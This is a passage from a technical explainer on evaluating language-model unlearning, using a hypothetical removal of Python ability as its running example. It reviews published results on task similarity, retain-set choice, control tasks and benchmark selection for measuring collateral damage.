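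In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) reproduced the peak in a small network that learned to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. They controlled exactly how similar the teachers were by setting the cosine between their weights, and found that forgetting was greatest at intermediate values. They suggest that the learner can devote separate neurons to each teacher when the two are unrelated, but that this becomes harder when they partly overlap.

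Their results also depend on when they measured forgetting. With identical teacher features, the network forgot quickly at first and then recovered. In a wider network, temporary forgetting had the lowest peak when the two tasks used unrelated features but combined them in the same way. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks used the same features and combined them in the same way.

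### When the peak disappears

The size of the model matters as well. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied linear regression in which the second task is a partly rotated version of the first. Let α be the share of dimensions that the rotation affects, so α = 0 means identical tasks and α = 1 means the least similar ones. When the model has far more parameters than it needs to fit the data, the worst-case expected forgetting, on a normalised scale, is

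α²(1 − α)².

This is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 or 0.9 it is only 0.0081. But when the model has barely enough parameters, the worst case becomes 2α, which rises steadily as the tasks become less similar.

Removing one task from a small model can harm unrelated tasks because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart. In a space with very many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a completely rotated task barely overlaps with the first task. In two dimensions, random directions are about 45 degrees apart on average, so even the least similar task overlaps substantially with the first.

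Goldfarb and colleagues saw a similar change in neural networks that they trained on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with a central square of pixels scrambled. In a network with 400 units per hidden layer, forgetting peaked when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide, in images 28 pixels wide. With 20 units per layer, the peak was less pronounced, and scrambling the whole image did about as much harm as scrambling part of it.

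Newer papers report conflicting results. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) supports the peak and attributes it to features that two tasks share but use in different directions. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) finds a peak for both LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning in one training regime. In another, where the network has specialised, forgetting falls as the tasks become more similar. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) also reports that forgetting rises steadily as tasks become less similar. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds no consistent relationship, and in some of its experiments forgetting was heavy for the most similar tasks. The peak occurs in some settings, but an evaluator cannot assume it will occur in a particular language model.

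### Removing a task is not learning one

The first-order term has the opposite sign when a task is removed rather than learned, because learning moves the weights against the task's gradient and removal moves them along it. If an old task's gradient is aligned with that gradient, the alignment protects the old task during learning but puts it at risk during removal. With the numbers used earlier (unit gradients, a step of 0.1 and a curvature of 8), the kept task's loss changes as follows.

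| Cosine between the gradients | Learning the other task | Removing the other task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| 0.05 | +0.035 | +0.045 |
| −0.6 | +0.10 | −0.02 |

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports the pattern this predicts for learning. It ranked examples whose gradients opposed each other by the strength of the conflict. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU, 137 of the forgotten questions were in the third with the strongest conflict and four were in the third with the weakest. Removal by gradient ascent reverses the training update, so strongly opposed questions should be the safest.

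Learning a task identical to an old one does the old one little lasting harm, but removing a task while keeping an identical one is impossible. In the simplified model of Ramasesh and colleagues, learning a new task harms an old one only if the two overlap and the model makes errors on the new task. Those errors shrink as the new task becomes more like the old one, because the old answers are still correct. Removal treats the old answers as wrong, so the error stays large where the overlap is greatest. This is a good reason to expect gradient ascent to harm the closest tasks most, even in models where learning does the most harm to tasks of intermediate similarity.

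Some removal methods teach the model something new, such as a refusal or a random label, and the continual-learning results may be more relevant to them. The harm to neighbours could then depend on how badly the new answers fit them. Dolgova and Stich tested this by replacing random labels with the predictions of a small model trained only on the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones. The drop on retained couch pictures shrank from 11.4 points to 2.2. The evidence is mixed, though, because on couch pictures outside the training data, the new labels fell 6.6 points short of the retrained reference, while random labels came within a point of it.

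If the removed task is writing Python, the most obvious other ability to test is writing Java. But training the model to refuse Python requests might also damage a less similar ability, such as writing spreadsheet formulas. An evaluation that covers only Java and conversation about holidays would miss that damage.

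## Choosing closely related tasks

Before choosing close tasks, the evaluator has to know which abilities the developer meant to keep. If the developer is removing Python, most cases are easy. The model should no longer be able to write a Python function, but it should still be able to write the same function in Java. But the developer may not have thought about translating an old Python script into Java, which the model can do only if it can still read Python.

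### Drawing the boundary

The evaluator should settle such cases with the developer before the removal. Afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever the model lost was part of the target. A first attempt might look like this:

| Should go | Must stay | Disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a Python function from a description | Writing the same function in Java | Translating a Python script into Java |
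| Finishing a half-written Python program | Explaining what a loop is | Predicting what a Python program prints |
| Fixing a bug in a Python script | Answering questions about pythons (the snakes) or Monty Python | Writing pseudocode that resembles Python |

The snake questions may look silly, but a model that has learned to react to the word "Python" would fail them.

When it is unclear whether a model should keep a related task, the reason for the removal often settles the question. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses copyright and privacy law to build a benchmark about 30 real books and 60 invented authors. US copyright law gives the owner of a book control over derivative works, so the model should forget how to rewrite or extend the story. It may still review or recommend the book, because that is usually fair use. Under privacy rules, the model should forget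 the invented authors' home and email addresses but remember their genres and awards. The benchmark has 987 questions to forget and 1,662 to keep, all about the same books and people, so a model that forgets everything about an author fails. Gradient ascent removed the private details, but it also removed much of what the model should have kept.

Even when the reason for removing a task is clear, people still disagree about whether the model should be able to answer some questions. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon, so a model that has lost its knowledge of biological weapons might reasonably fail the question or answer it.

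Disputed questions should be scored separately because they can account for most of the measured loss. Suppose an evaluator has 150 questions that clearly belong to kept tasks and 50 disputed ones, and the original model answers 80 percent of each group correctly. After the removal, the model answers 117 of the 150 correctly and none of the 50. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points if the evaluator leaves out the disputed questions, and by 21.5 points if the evaluator counts them as part of the kept tasks.

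### Using a retrained model as the standard

Comparison with a retrained reference would take some of these decisions out of the developer's hands. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget data, and *R* everything in *D* except *F*. Training involves chance, so repeated training on *R* would give a range of slightly different models. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as a procedure that produces the same range of models with the same probabilities:

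distribution of Unlearn(model trained on *D*, *F*) = distribution of Train(*R*).

Approximate unlearning only requires the distance between the two distributions to stay below a chosen limit. This distance can be measured between the models' behaviour instead of their weights. Under this standard, a developer could settle whether the edited model should still write pseudocode by training a model without Python and checking whether that model can write it.

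Someone still has to choose *F*. A Java tutorial that explains each idea by comparing it with Python could be included in *F* or left out, and the retrained model's abilities depend on thousands of such choices.

The experiment is also usually too expensive. Hu and colleagues add that the people doing the removal may not have the original training data and may be unable to trace a behaviour to particular examples. Yoon and colleagues accept this and suggest repeating only the last stage of training, retraining a smaller model, or using a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget data. Large models usually see Python throughout their main training, so a useful earlier copy is unlikely to exist. Retraining a smaller model is therefore the realistic option for a Python removal.

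The original model remains the baseline for measuring collateral damage, but a model retrained without the target task can help explain the damage. The gap between the original and retrained models estimates how much is lost by never training on the target task. Any further loss in the edited model comes from the removal method, and a better method might avoid it.

### A wide or a narrow margin

A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has a good reason to remove more than is strictly necessary, because a model that keeps too much might help someone build a weapon, while one that loses too much becomes a worse chemistry tutor. Hazardous material is also mixed into ordinary documents, so a filter that catches nearly all of it will also catch much harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 percent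 of the relevant documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flags are harmless.

But far more people need help with medicine or ordinary biology than want to make a weapon, and a wide margin takes that help away from all of them.

Shilov and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the trade-off. They trained models with 254 million parameters from scratch on English Wikipedia, where biology makes up 3.7 percent of the text. For one model they left out only the articles that a classifier labelled as biology. For another they also left out medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. They measured prediction loss on biology, on those three adjacent subjects, and on general subjects such as culture and history, using 5,000 held-out articles in each subcategory.

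The wide filter made the model worse at biology than the narrow one did, but it did disproportionate damage to the adjacent subjects. Shilov and colleagues also retrained both models on a mixture containing biology until they matched an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens of biology after the narrow filter and 92 million after the wide one. Removing three whole subjects therefore increased resistance to relearning by about 8 percent, which seems too little to justify the damage for most purposes. However, the models were small and Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction loss, so the balance could be different when removing knowledge of a real weapon from a large model.

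Even with the narrow filter, which kept every article on the adjacent subjects, the model was worse at those subjects than the unfiltered model. Shilov and colleagues expected this, since biology presumably helps a model to predict text about medicine. A developer who requires no decline in the closest subjects may therefore be asking for more than even perfect removal can achieve. Both filters improved the loss on general subjects, because the models spent more of their training on those subjects. An evaluator who tested only culture and history would have seen this improvement and missed the damage to the adjacent subjects.

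Shilov and colleagues' method is an alternative to filtering at either width. It reserves a small part of the network for biology during training and erases that part afterwards. The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but its loss on the adjacent subjects fell between theirs. It was also slightly worse at general subjects than the unfiltered model, by about as much as a 5 percent cut in training compute would cause.

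A narrow margin seems right for Python, because it does little harm if the model can still read a Python script, and many people would miss the ability to translate one. For hazardous knowledge, the developer might choose a wide margin, but the evaluator should still test the abilities inside it and report how much of them the model lost.

### When the target and the kept material overlap

A clearly defined boundary can still be hard for a removal method to follow. To test this, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK, a benchmark in which the document to be forgotten also contains facts that the model should keep. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other sixty appear in only one each, twelve per document.

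The model must forget the first document, including the twelve professors who appear only there, but remember the sixty whom the other four documents also describe. Because the dataset is so small, Jeung and colleagues were able to train the same Llama-3-8B model on only the other four documents, as a reference. The first three columns below show word overlap with the correct answers, out of 100. The last column shows the average over six general benchmarks.

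| Model | Facts only in the removed document (target) | Facts in all five documents (kept) | Facts only in the other documents (kept) | General benchmarks (kept) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

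The retrained reference lost the target facts and kept almost all the shared ones, which shows that the boundary is achievable. All nine methods that Jeung and colleagues tested scored much lower than the reference on the shared facts, by 24 to 65 points, but at most 5 points lower on the general benchmarks. Several of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, so guessing would have raised the scores, but that probably explains only part of the contrast.

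The scores on facts found only in the other documents need more careful interpretation. Jeung and colleagues stopped each run after the first pass through the data that took this score below 70, so some loss was guaranteed. The retrained reference also scored 3.9 points below the original model on these facts. Gradient ascent lost 36.2 points, so about 32 of those points came from the method rather than the document's absence.

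A single prompt can also contain both target material and material the model should keep. Hu and colleagues tested this with BLUR, a benchmark that pairs a question about the removed subject with a harmless one. In one prompt, the model must say what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then name a kingdom from a different series of novels. The researchers measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in order, in the edited model's answer. The scores below are for gradient ascent, and a score of 1 would mean that the whole answer reappeared.

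| Removed subject | Harmless question alone | Same question joined to one about the removed subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| Hazardous biology and chemistry | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| Famous people | 0.249 | 0.092 |

These large drops probably exaggerate the damage. Hu and colleagues list no such score for the original model, whose wording can also change when it has two questions to answer. In one of their examples, the original model explains Euler's theorem quite differently in the joint prompt. An evaluator who uses this test should also give the joint prompts to the original model.

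Another test in BLUR avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions. Hu and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced a wrong option with a term from the removed subject. In an algebra question, for example, they replaced one of the numbers with "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The right answer remained and the new option was absurd, but the accuracy of a model edited with RMU still fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent. For models edited with gradient ascent or NPO, accuracy either barely changed or improved. Because RMU scrambles representations of forget data, a single term from that data may be enough to disrupt the model's answer to an unrelated question.

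*RA²* (2026) calls the ability to answer harmless questions near forget-related material "forget-adjacent utility" and shows how ordinary scores can miss a loss of this ability. One edited model scored 56.6 percent on plain MMLU but 41.8 percent when material from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP accompanied the questions. Using fewer reference points in the removal method lowered scores by 1 point on plain MMLU and by almost 5 on the mixed version.

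For the Python removal, an evaluator can add a sentence to each Java exercise saying that the old version of the program was in Python. This is a realistic request, and it takes almost no effort to test.

### Similar subjects and shared skills

After setting the boundary, the evaluator needs specific tasks just outside it. One way to find them is by subject matter. The evaluator can find the category that contains the forget data and list the categories beside it, much as Shilov and colleagues picked medicine, chemistry and environment from Wikipedia's topics. For Python, this gives other programming languages. Those with similar uses should come first, as Python and Bash would for Perl.

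When the target is a set of facts, *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes direct neighbours, which are linked to the target, from indirect ones, which only resemble it. If a model must forget J. K. Rowling, Emma Watson is a direct neighbour because she starred in the Harry Potter films. Mark Twain is an indirect neighbour because he was also a writer.

The questions must also be difficult enough, because a model that has lost advanced Java may still pass beginners' exercises. For hazardous knowledge, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a set of expert-level questions on biology and cybersecurity that are close to the WMDP questions but safe to answer. MMLU cannot replace this set because most of its questions are on other subjects.

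Two tasks on quite different subjects may still need the same skills. To find them, the evaluator can take a few examples of the target task and write down everything the model has to do to solve them. Suppose the exercise is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model has to plan a method, notice the awkward cases and write valid Python. Only the last is specific to Python, so the others suggest tasks to test:

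- Planning: explain in English how to find the second-largest number in a list.
- Awkward cases: say what could go wrong if the list is 5, 5, 3.
- Writing valid code: write the function in Java.

These tasks also help to locate the damage. If the model can still explain the method but its Java no longer runs, it has probably lost something about writing code. If the explanation is wrong too, the loss is more general and is likely to affect tasks that have nothing to do with programming. The original model has to be able to do each task, because otherwise a failure after the removal is not evidence of damage.

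### Questions with the same form

Questions can also be similar in form, which is easy to miss when choosing them by subject. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten public figures and compared three sets of questions about other people. The first set was about people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from those of the ten. The second was about people in the same professions. The third was about people in neither group, but its questions had the same form as those in the forget data. For example, if the model had to forget when J. K. Rowling was born, the third set might include a question about when Nelson Mandela was born.

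They measured form by replacing names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity is

1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer question).

Changing "When was {X} born?" to "Where was {X} born?" takes two edits, and the longer question has 19 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/19, or 0.89. Chang and Lee treated a similarity of 0.75 or more as the same form and 0.4 or less as a different form. "On which river did {X} work as a steamboat pilot?" has 49 characters, 31 more than "When was {X} born?", so changing one to the other takes at least 31 edits and the similarity is at most 0.37. The questions in the first two sets all differed in form from the forget data, which separates the effect of form from the effect of subject.

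They tried four methods, each tuned to cause about the same amount of forgetting: gradient ascent, NPO, training the model to answer "I don't know", and direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer such refusals to the true answers. The table shows how far the score on each set fell, as a percentage of the original score. The score averages four measures of the quality of the model's answers.

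| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same question form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |

Under every method, scores fell most on questions with the same form as the target, even though their subjects were the least related to it. These questions started with a higher score than the other two sets, so their score had more room to drop, but it also ended lower.

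Chang and Lee say that the same pattern holds on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, but the scores they list do not support this. Under gradient ascent, questions with the same form lost 35 percent and those from the same domain lost 42 percent. Under NPO, both lost 61 percent. Each set had only 34 questions. The finding therefore rests mainly on one model and ten public figures, which is too little to conclude that form generally matters more than subject. It is still good evidence that an evaluator should test both.

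It is also unclear what "form" means here. Chang and Lee rewrote the questions in three ways and tested again. Questions that had originally shared the form of the forget data still lost more than the others, by 7 to 9 percentage points under gradient ascent and NPO and by 2 to 3 under the other methods. If the loss depended only on wording, rewriting the questions should have closed the gap. Perhaps it depends on the kind of fact requested, since "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is a request for a date of birth however one phrases it.

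Chang and Lee also report that scores on questions of the same form about companies fell 84 percent under gradient ascent, more than scores on those about people. But for companies, creative works, fictional characters and products, they give the same scores under gradient ascent as under NPO. That looks like a copying error, so these figures deserve little weight.

To apply this to Python, the evaluator can replace the specific content of the forget data with placeholders and see which sentences recur. Many MBPP exercises begin "Write a function to", so requests such as "Write a letter to" or "Write a recipe to" are worth including, though an evaluator who thought only about programming would miss them.

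### Overlap inside the model

The remaining approach is to look for tasks that use the same parts of the model, whatever they look like from outside. The neuron score that Pochinkov and Schoots used for pruning offers one way to do this. For each neuron they calculated

(importance for the forget data) / (importance for the retain data + ε),

where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a high score matters much more for the target than for the kept task. If few neurons have high scores, the two tasks will be hard to separate.

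An evaluator can use the same measurements to rank candidate tasks. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, and the evaluator lists the 1,000 that are most active on Python. If 600 of these are also among the 1,000 most active on Java, and only 50 are among the 1,000 most active on holiday conversation, Java is much closer to Python. Two unrelated lists would share about 10 neurons by chance. Some neurons are active on almost any text, so the evaluator should leave them out of the lists.

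In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots tested two pairs of text datasets on models that are now old. In the first pair, they removed code and kept general text, after filtering most of the code out of the general text. The largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, lost only 5 percent of its accuracy on general text when it lost about 35 percent on code, and 20 percent when it lost 80 percent on code. The damage to general text therefore rose from one point for every seven points lost on code to one for every three over the next 45 points.

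The second pair, Python and code in general, was harder to separate, as one would expect if programming languages share neurons. But Pochinkov and Schoots describe their Python data as a subset of their code data. If they left the Python files in the retain set, some of the difficulty came from that overlap, because the model had to keep part of what it was meant to lose. A cleaner test would include only the other languages in the retain set.

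Gradients are another measure of overlap, for the reasons shown by the one-step calculation. Tian and colleagues compared the gradients for the material to forget and the material to keep in each part of the model, then changed only the parts where the two gradients pointed in sufficiently different directions. An evaluator can instead look for kept tasks whose gradients point in similar directions to the target's. An evaluator can also use the distances between representations that Xu and colleagues measured.

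High overlap is a good reason to add a task to the list, but none of these measurements should be the only reason to leave one out. *Reveal and Release* describes training one LoRA correction on code, to be subtracted from the model, and another on mathematics, to be added. The measured overlap between the main directions of the two corrections was only 0.04, where identical directions would have scored 0.35. The model's mathematics score on GSM8K still fell from 74.4 to 65.1 percent after code was removed.

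### Keeping test tasks apart from retain data

That fall in GSM8K is informative because the researchers had tried to prevent it. They chose to protect mathematics because it shares neurons with programming, and they used GSM8K training problems as retain data. The removal worked almost perfectly, cutting the pass rate on MBPP from 69.3 to 0.3 percent, but the model still lost about an eighth of its GSM8K score.

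A drop on a protected task shows real damage, and similar unprotected tasks have probably suffered at least as much. A stable score is much less informative. In the same comparison, RMU kept the full GSM8K score while its MBPP score fell to 20.6 percent. RMU may have done little harm to mathematics, or it may have preserved performance on GSM8K problems and little else. Testing a different kind of mathematics, such as geometry, would help distinguish these possibilities.

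The other experiment in *Reveal and Release* on keeping related abilities has the same limitation. The model had to stop recognising names of people in a text while still recognising organisations, concepts, places and dates. All four of these types were in the retain data, and recognition of organisations improved from 45.0 to 52.4 out of 100. The experiment did not test whether the model could still recognise types left out of the retain data, such as product names.

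In Chang and Lee's results, the choice of retain data (the data used for ordinary training during the removal) changed the measured loss by about 15 points, with the same test questions and removal methods. When the retain data were questions with the same form as the forget data, scores on new questions of that form fell by an average of 47 percent. When the retain data came from either of the other two sets, those scores fell by 61 or 62 percent. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Scores on neighbouring questions were 0.58 with neighbouring questions as retain data and 0.56 with general Wikipedia text.

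Protecting typical retain data may give little protection to the tasks closest to the removed one. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares protecting a small set of examples closest in meaning to the forget data with protecting a small set most typical of the retain data. The typical examples preserved general structure but gave weaker protection where the model was most likely to confuse kept and forgotten material. So a developer who protects the model with ordinary text should expect good general scores but still test closely related tasks.

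To test a removal from an existing model, the evaluator needs held-out tasks, meaning closely related tasks with no examples in the retain data, as well as separate test questions. Separate questions alone don't make a task independent of the removal. Shilov and colleagues tested their model on articles it had never seen, but it had trained on thousands of others about medicine and chemistry. This suited their purpose of measuring how well the model learned those subjects.

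A task can also stop being an independent test if the developer uses its scores to choose settings. In *Reveal and Release*, a score on the retain data helped decide how strongly to apply each correction. If a developer tries thirty settings and picks the one with the best Java score, that score will overstate the chosen model's Java ability, even if the retain data contained no Java exercises.

For the Python removal, the evaluator and the developer could divide the close tasks like this before the work starts:

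| Task | Why it is close | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JavaScript exercises | Similar subject | Protected |
| GSM8K | Overlap inside the model | Protected |
| Java exercises, with and without a mention of Python | Similar subject | Held out |
| Explaining an algorithm in English | Shared skill | Held out |
| Spreadsheet formulas | Shared skill | Held out |
| "Write a letter to" requests | Same question form | Held out |

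Suppose JavaScript then loses 2 percentage points and Java loses 12. The developer will probably want to add Java exercises to the retain data and run the removal again. This is a sensible repair, but it makes Java a protected task, so the evaluator needs another language, such as Rust, to find out whether the repair helped anything except Java.

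## Choosing dissimilar tasks

Suppose a developer removes Python and the model's Java score falls from 40 to 5 percent. The model may have lost only programming, or it may be unable to write a coherent sentence. The developer can't tell which from close tasks like Java, but could find out by asking the model a few questions about holidays. Distant tasks are also worth testing when the close ones look fine, because a large change to the weights can harm abilities whose gradients are barely aligned with the target's.

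### What distant tasks detect

Dissimilar tasks are most obviously useful for detecting a general breakdown. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) tried to remove single abilities from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. After each removal, they tested the model on 24 tasks, from translation to moral reasoning, with about 50 questions per task. One target was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "Ann and Tom sat down, and Ann passed the salt to" with "Tom". The table shows four of the methods they compared on this target.

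| Method | Fall on the target (points) | Perplexity on general text | Average over 24 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | – | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| DiffMean | 18 | 210 | 0.05 |
| Causal Tracing | 38 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Attribution Patching | 30 | 19.7 | 0.25 |
| SCALPEL | 43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |

DiffMean finds the layers whose activations differ most between examples that the model gets right and examples that it gets wrong. Fu and colleagues then added noise to the ten components that mattered most. Judged by the target alone, this was the mildest edit in the table, but it multiplied perplexity by 19 and ruined almost everything else the model could do. Either distant measure exposes this at once. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to DiffMean, since researchers normally use it to locate abilities, not to remove them.)

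A model can also lose its fluency and still do fairly well on multiple choice. Li and colleagues, who compiled the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, tried the unlearning method LLMU on Zephyr-7B. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 45.2 percent, still well above chance. On MT-Bench, where another model rates the replies in a conversation, the score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

After unlearning, a model sometimes still writes fluent sentences, but they no longer answer the question. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) used LLMU to remove harmful content from a Mistral model, then asked it for the best way to lose weight. It replied with a remark about the smell of freedom and sugarcane in Cuba. This may be because LLMU pairs the forget data with irrelevant answers during training. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text could easily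 miss this fault.

Removing a task can also make a model refuse requests it should answer. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept images as well as text. One removal method, PO, raised the refusal rate on harmless requests about subjects such as cooking and gardening from 1.25 to 32.5 percent.

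Finally, testing dissimilar tasks can reveal unexpected links. When Fu and colleagues tried to remove the ability to sort things into categories, accuracy on that task fell only from 76.9 to 74.4 percent. But the average over the 24 tasks fell by 6.3 points, which is equivalent to about one and a half tasks dropping from 100 percent to zero.

### Where control tasks come from

Researchers often call a distant task of this kind a control task. Ilharco, Ribeiro, Wortsman and colleagues used the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), an early and influential paper on changing a model by adding and subtracting weights. They fine-tuned a model on one task and took the difference between the new weights and the old:

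task vector = (fine-tuned weights) − (original weights).

Adding this vector to the original weights gives the model the skill. To remove the skill, they subtracted it instead:

edited weights = (original weights) − λ × (task vector),

where λ sets the strength of the removal. For image models, the targets included recognising handwritten digits and satellite pictures, and the control task was ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. When they made a language model less toxic, they checked its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

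A control task is necessary because a developer can usually lower the target score further by raising λ, until the model stops working. A single control task can set a limit on λ, but it covers only one ability. A model that still predicts Wikipedia text well may have lost the ability to do arithmetic or write Spanish.

### Covering separate abilities

An evaluator can start by listing what people use the model for and grouping those uses into abilities that could plausibly fail separately. Each ability needs at least one test. The benchmarks below are common choices.

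| Ability | Benchmark | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU | Choose among four answers in 57 academic subjects |
| | TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions in a few words |
| Everyday reasoning | HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation of a short scene |
| | WinoGrande | Decide which of two nouns fills a gap |
| | COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event |
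| Scientific reasoning | ARC | Answer school science questions |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Work through school word problems |
| Code | HumanEval | Write short Python functions that pass unit tests |
| Long-form writing | MT-Bench | Reply to open requests and follow-up questions |
| Instruction following | IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit |
| Other languages | MGSM | Solve GSM8K problems in ten other languages |

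When Python is the task being removed, HumanEval measures the target ability. GSM8K is one of the protected tasks, so other mathematics problems would be a better test of collateral damage. The Spanish portion of MGSM requires both mathematics and Spanish, so the evaluator should compare its score with the English score. If both scores fall, the model has probably lost mathematics, and if only the Spanish score falls, it has probably lost Spanish.

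A long list of benchmarks can still leave some abilities untested. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) removed knowledge of famous people from Mistral-7B, one person at a time, and averaged the model's scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, COPA, two versions of ARC, LAMBADA (word prediction) and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). With NPO, the average fell only from 62.2 to 57.1 percent.

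The model was also tested on facts about 20 other people. The test used only facts that the original model knew, so the original model's score was 100 percent by construction. After NPO, the model could supply only 31.4 percent of these people's attributes, such as their occupation or birthplace, and could name the person in a Wikipedia passage only 11.2 percent of the time. None of the seven benchmarks mainly tests knowledge of people. TriviaQA would probably have shown much of this loss.

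Several of the benchmarks in the table are multiple-choice, and a broken model can pass those. The tests for at least mathematics, long-form writing and instruction following should therefore require written answers. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports results on MMLU, GSM8K and TriviaQA. These are a reasonable minimum for knowledge and mathematics, but they don't test conversation.

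Perplexity on general text is a useful addition, but it does not rank damage the same way the tasks do. When Fu and colleagues used their own method to remove common-sense reasoning, perplexity rose from 11.1 to 12.4, while the 24-task average fell from 0.497 to 0.379. When they removed language generation, perplexity rose to 50.6, but the average fell less, to 0.415.

As with close tasks, the evaluator must check that none of these tests overlaps with the retain data. Ko and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as retain data for three methods. TruthfulQA scores then rose from 56.0 percent to between 57.5 and 60.7 percent, while MT-Bench ratings fell from 6.70 to between 5.08 and 6.04. An average that included TruthfulQA would have hidden part of the damage.

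### Leaving out tests that cannot show a loss

Before the removal, the evaluator should run every test on the original model and drop those on which it scores close to chance. A model that is already guessing has nothing to lose. A useful way to express a loss is

share of ability lost = (before − after) / (before − chance).

Li and colleagues tried removing physics from Zephyr-7B and used school and college mathematics as a task to keep. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 34.6 to 33.5 percent, which they describe as almost unchanged. But the original model scored only 9.6 points above chance, so even a complete loss of mathematics would have looked modest. The model lost about 11 percent of its ability above chance. When they removed economics, accuracy on econometrics fell from 45.6 to 36.8 percent, a drop of 8.8 points, or 43 percent of the model's ability above chance.

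Scores near 100 percent can hide damage, because a model can become considerably worse before it fails any very easy questions. The strongest current models score close to the maximum on MMLU and GSM8K, so they need harder tests, such as MMLU-Pro. For a four-option test, a score between about 40 and 90 percent before the removal seems sensible.

The upper limit on the starting score matters less than the lower one, because a large fall from a near-perfect score is still good evidence of damage. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* uses 100 safe biology questions close to the hazardous ones. Zephyr-7B answered 98 of them correctly before RMU and 47 after. The result would have been hard to interpret only if the score had stayed stable.

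### How an average hides a local loss

The effect of one subject on an average is its share of the questions multiplied by its change in accuracy. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), MMLU has 15,908 questions in total. The part that evaluators normally score has 14,042, of which 166 are about virology. A fall of 30 points in virology therefore moves the total by

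30 × 166 / 14,042 ≈ 0.35 points.

This is almost exactly what happened when Li and colleagues used CUT, the early form of RMU, to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two models. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
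| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Zephyr-7B went from 87 correct virology answers to 38, about what guessing would give. Some of that drop may be intended, since virology overlaps with the target, but Li and colleagues regard the loss of introductory virology as a fault. Yi-34B's score fell by 38 points in computer security and by 3.9 points overall.

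Reporting a few subjects separately helps only if they include the ones that unlearning damaged. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness* describes college biology as closely related to the biology that WMDP unlearning removes. Zephyr-7B's college biology score hardly changed, so an evaluator who added only that subject would still have missed the loss in virology. Reporting all 57 subjects is easy, so there is little reason to report only a few.

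The newer results in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* also show that broader tests dilute the measured damage. After RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 58.7 to 57.6 percent on all of MMLU, from 72.0 to 69.2 percent on school and college biology, and by 51 points on the 100 safe questions. A language model wrote the safe questions, and no human expert checked the biology ones among them. But the original model answered 98 of the 100 correctly, so bad questions probably explain little of the fall.

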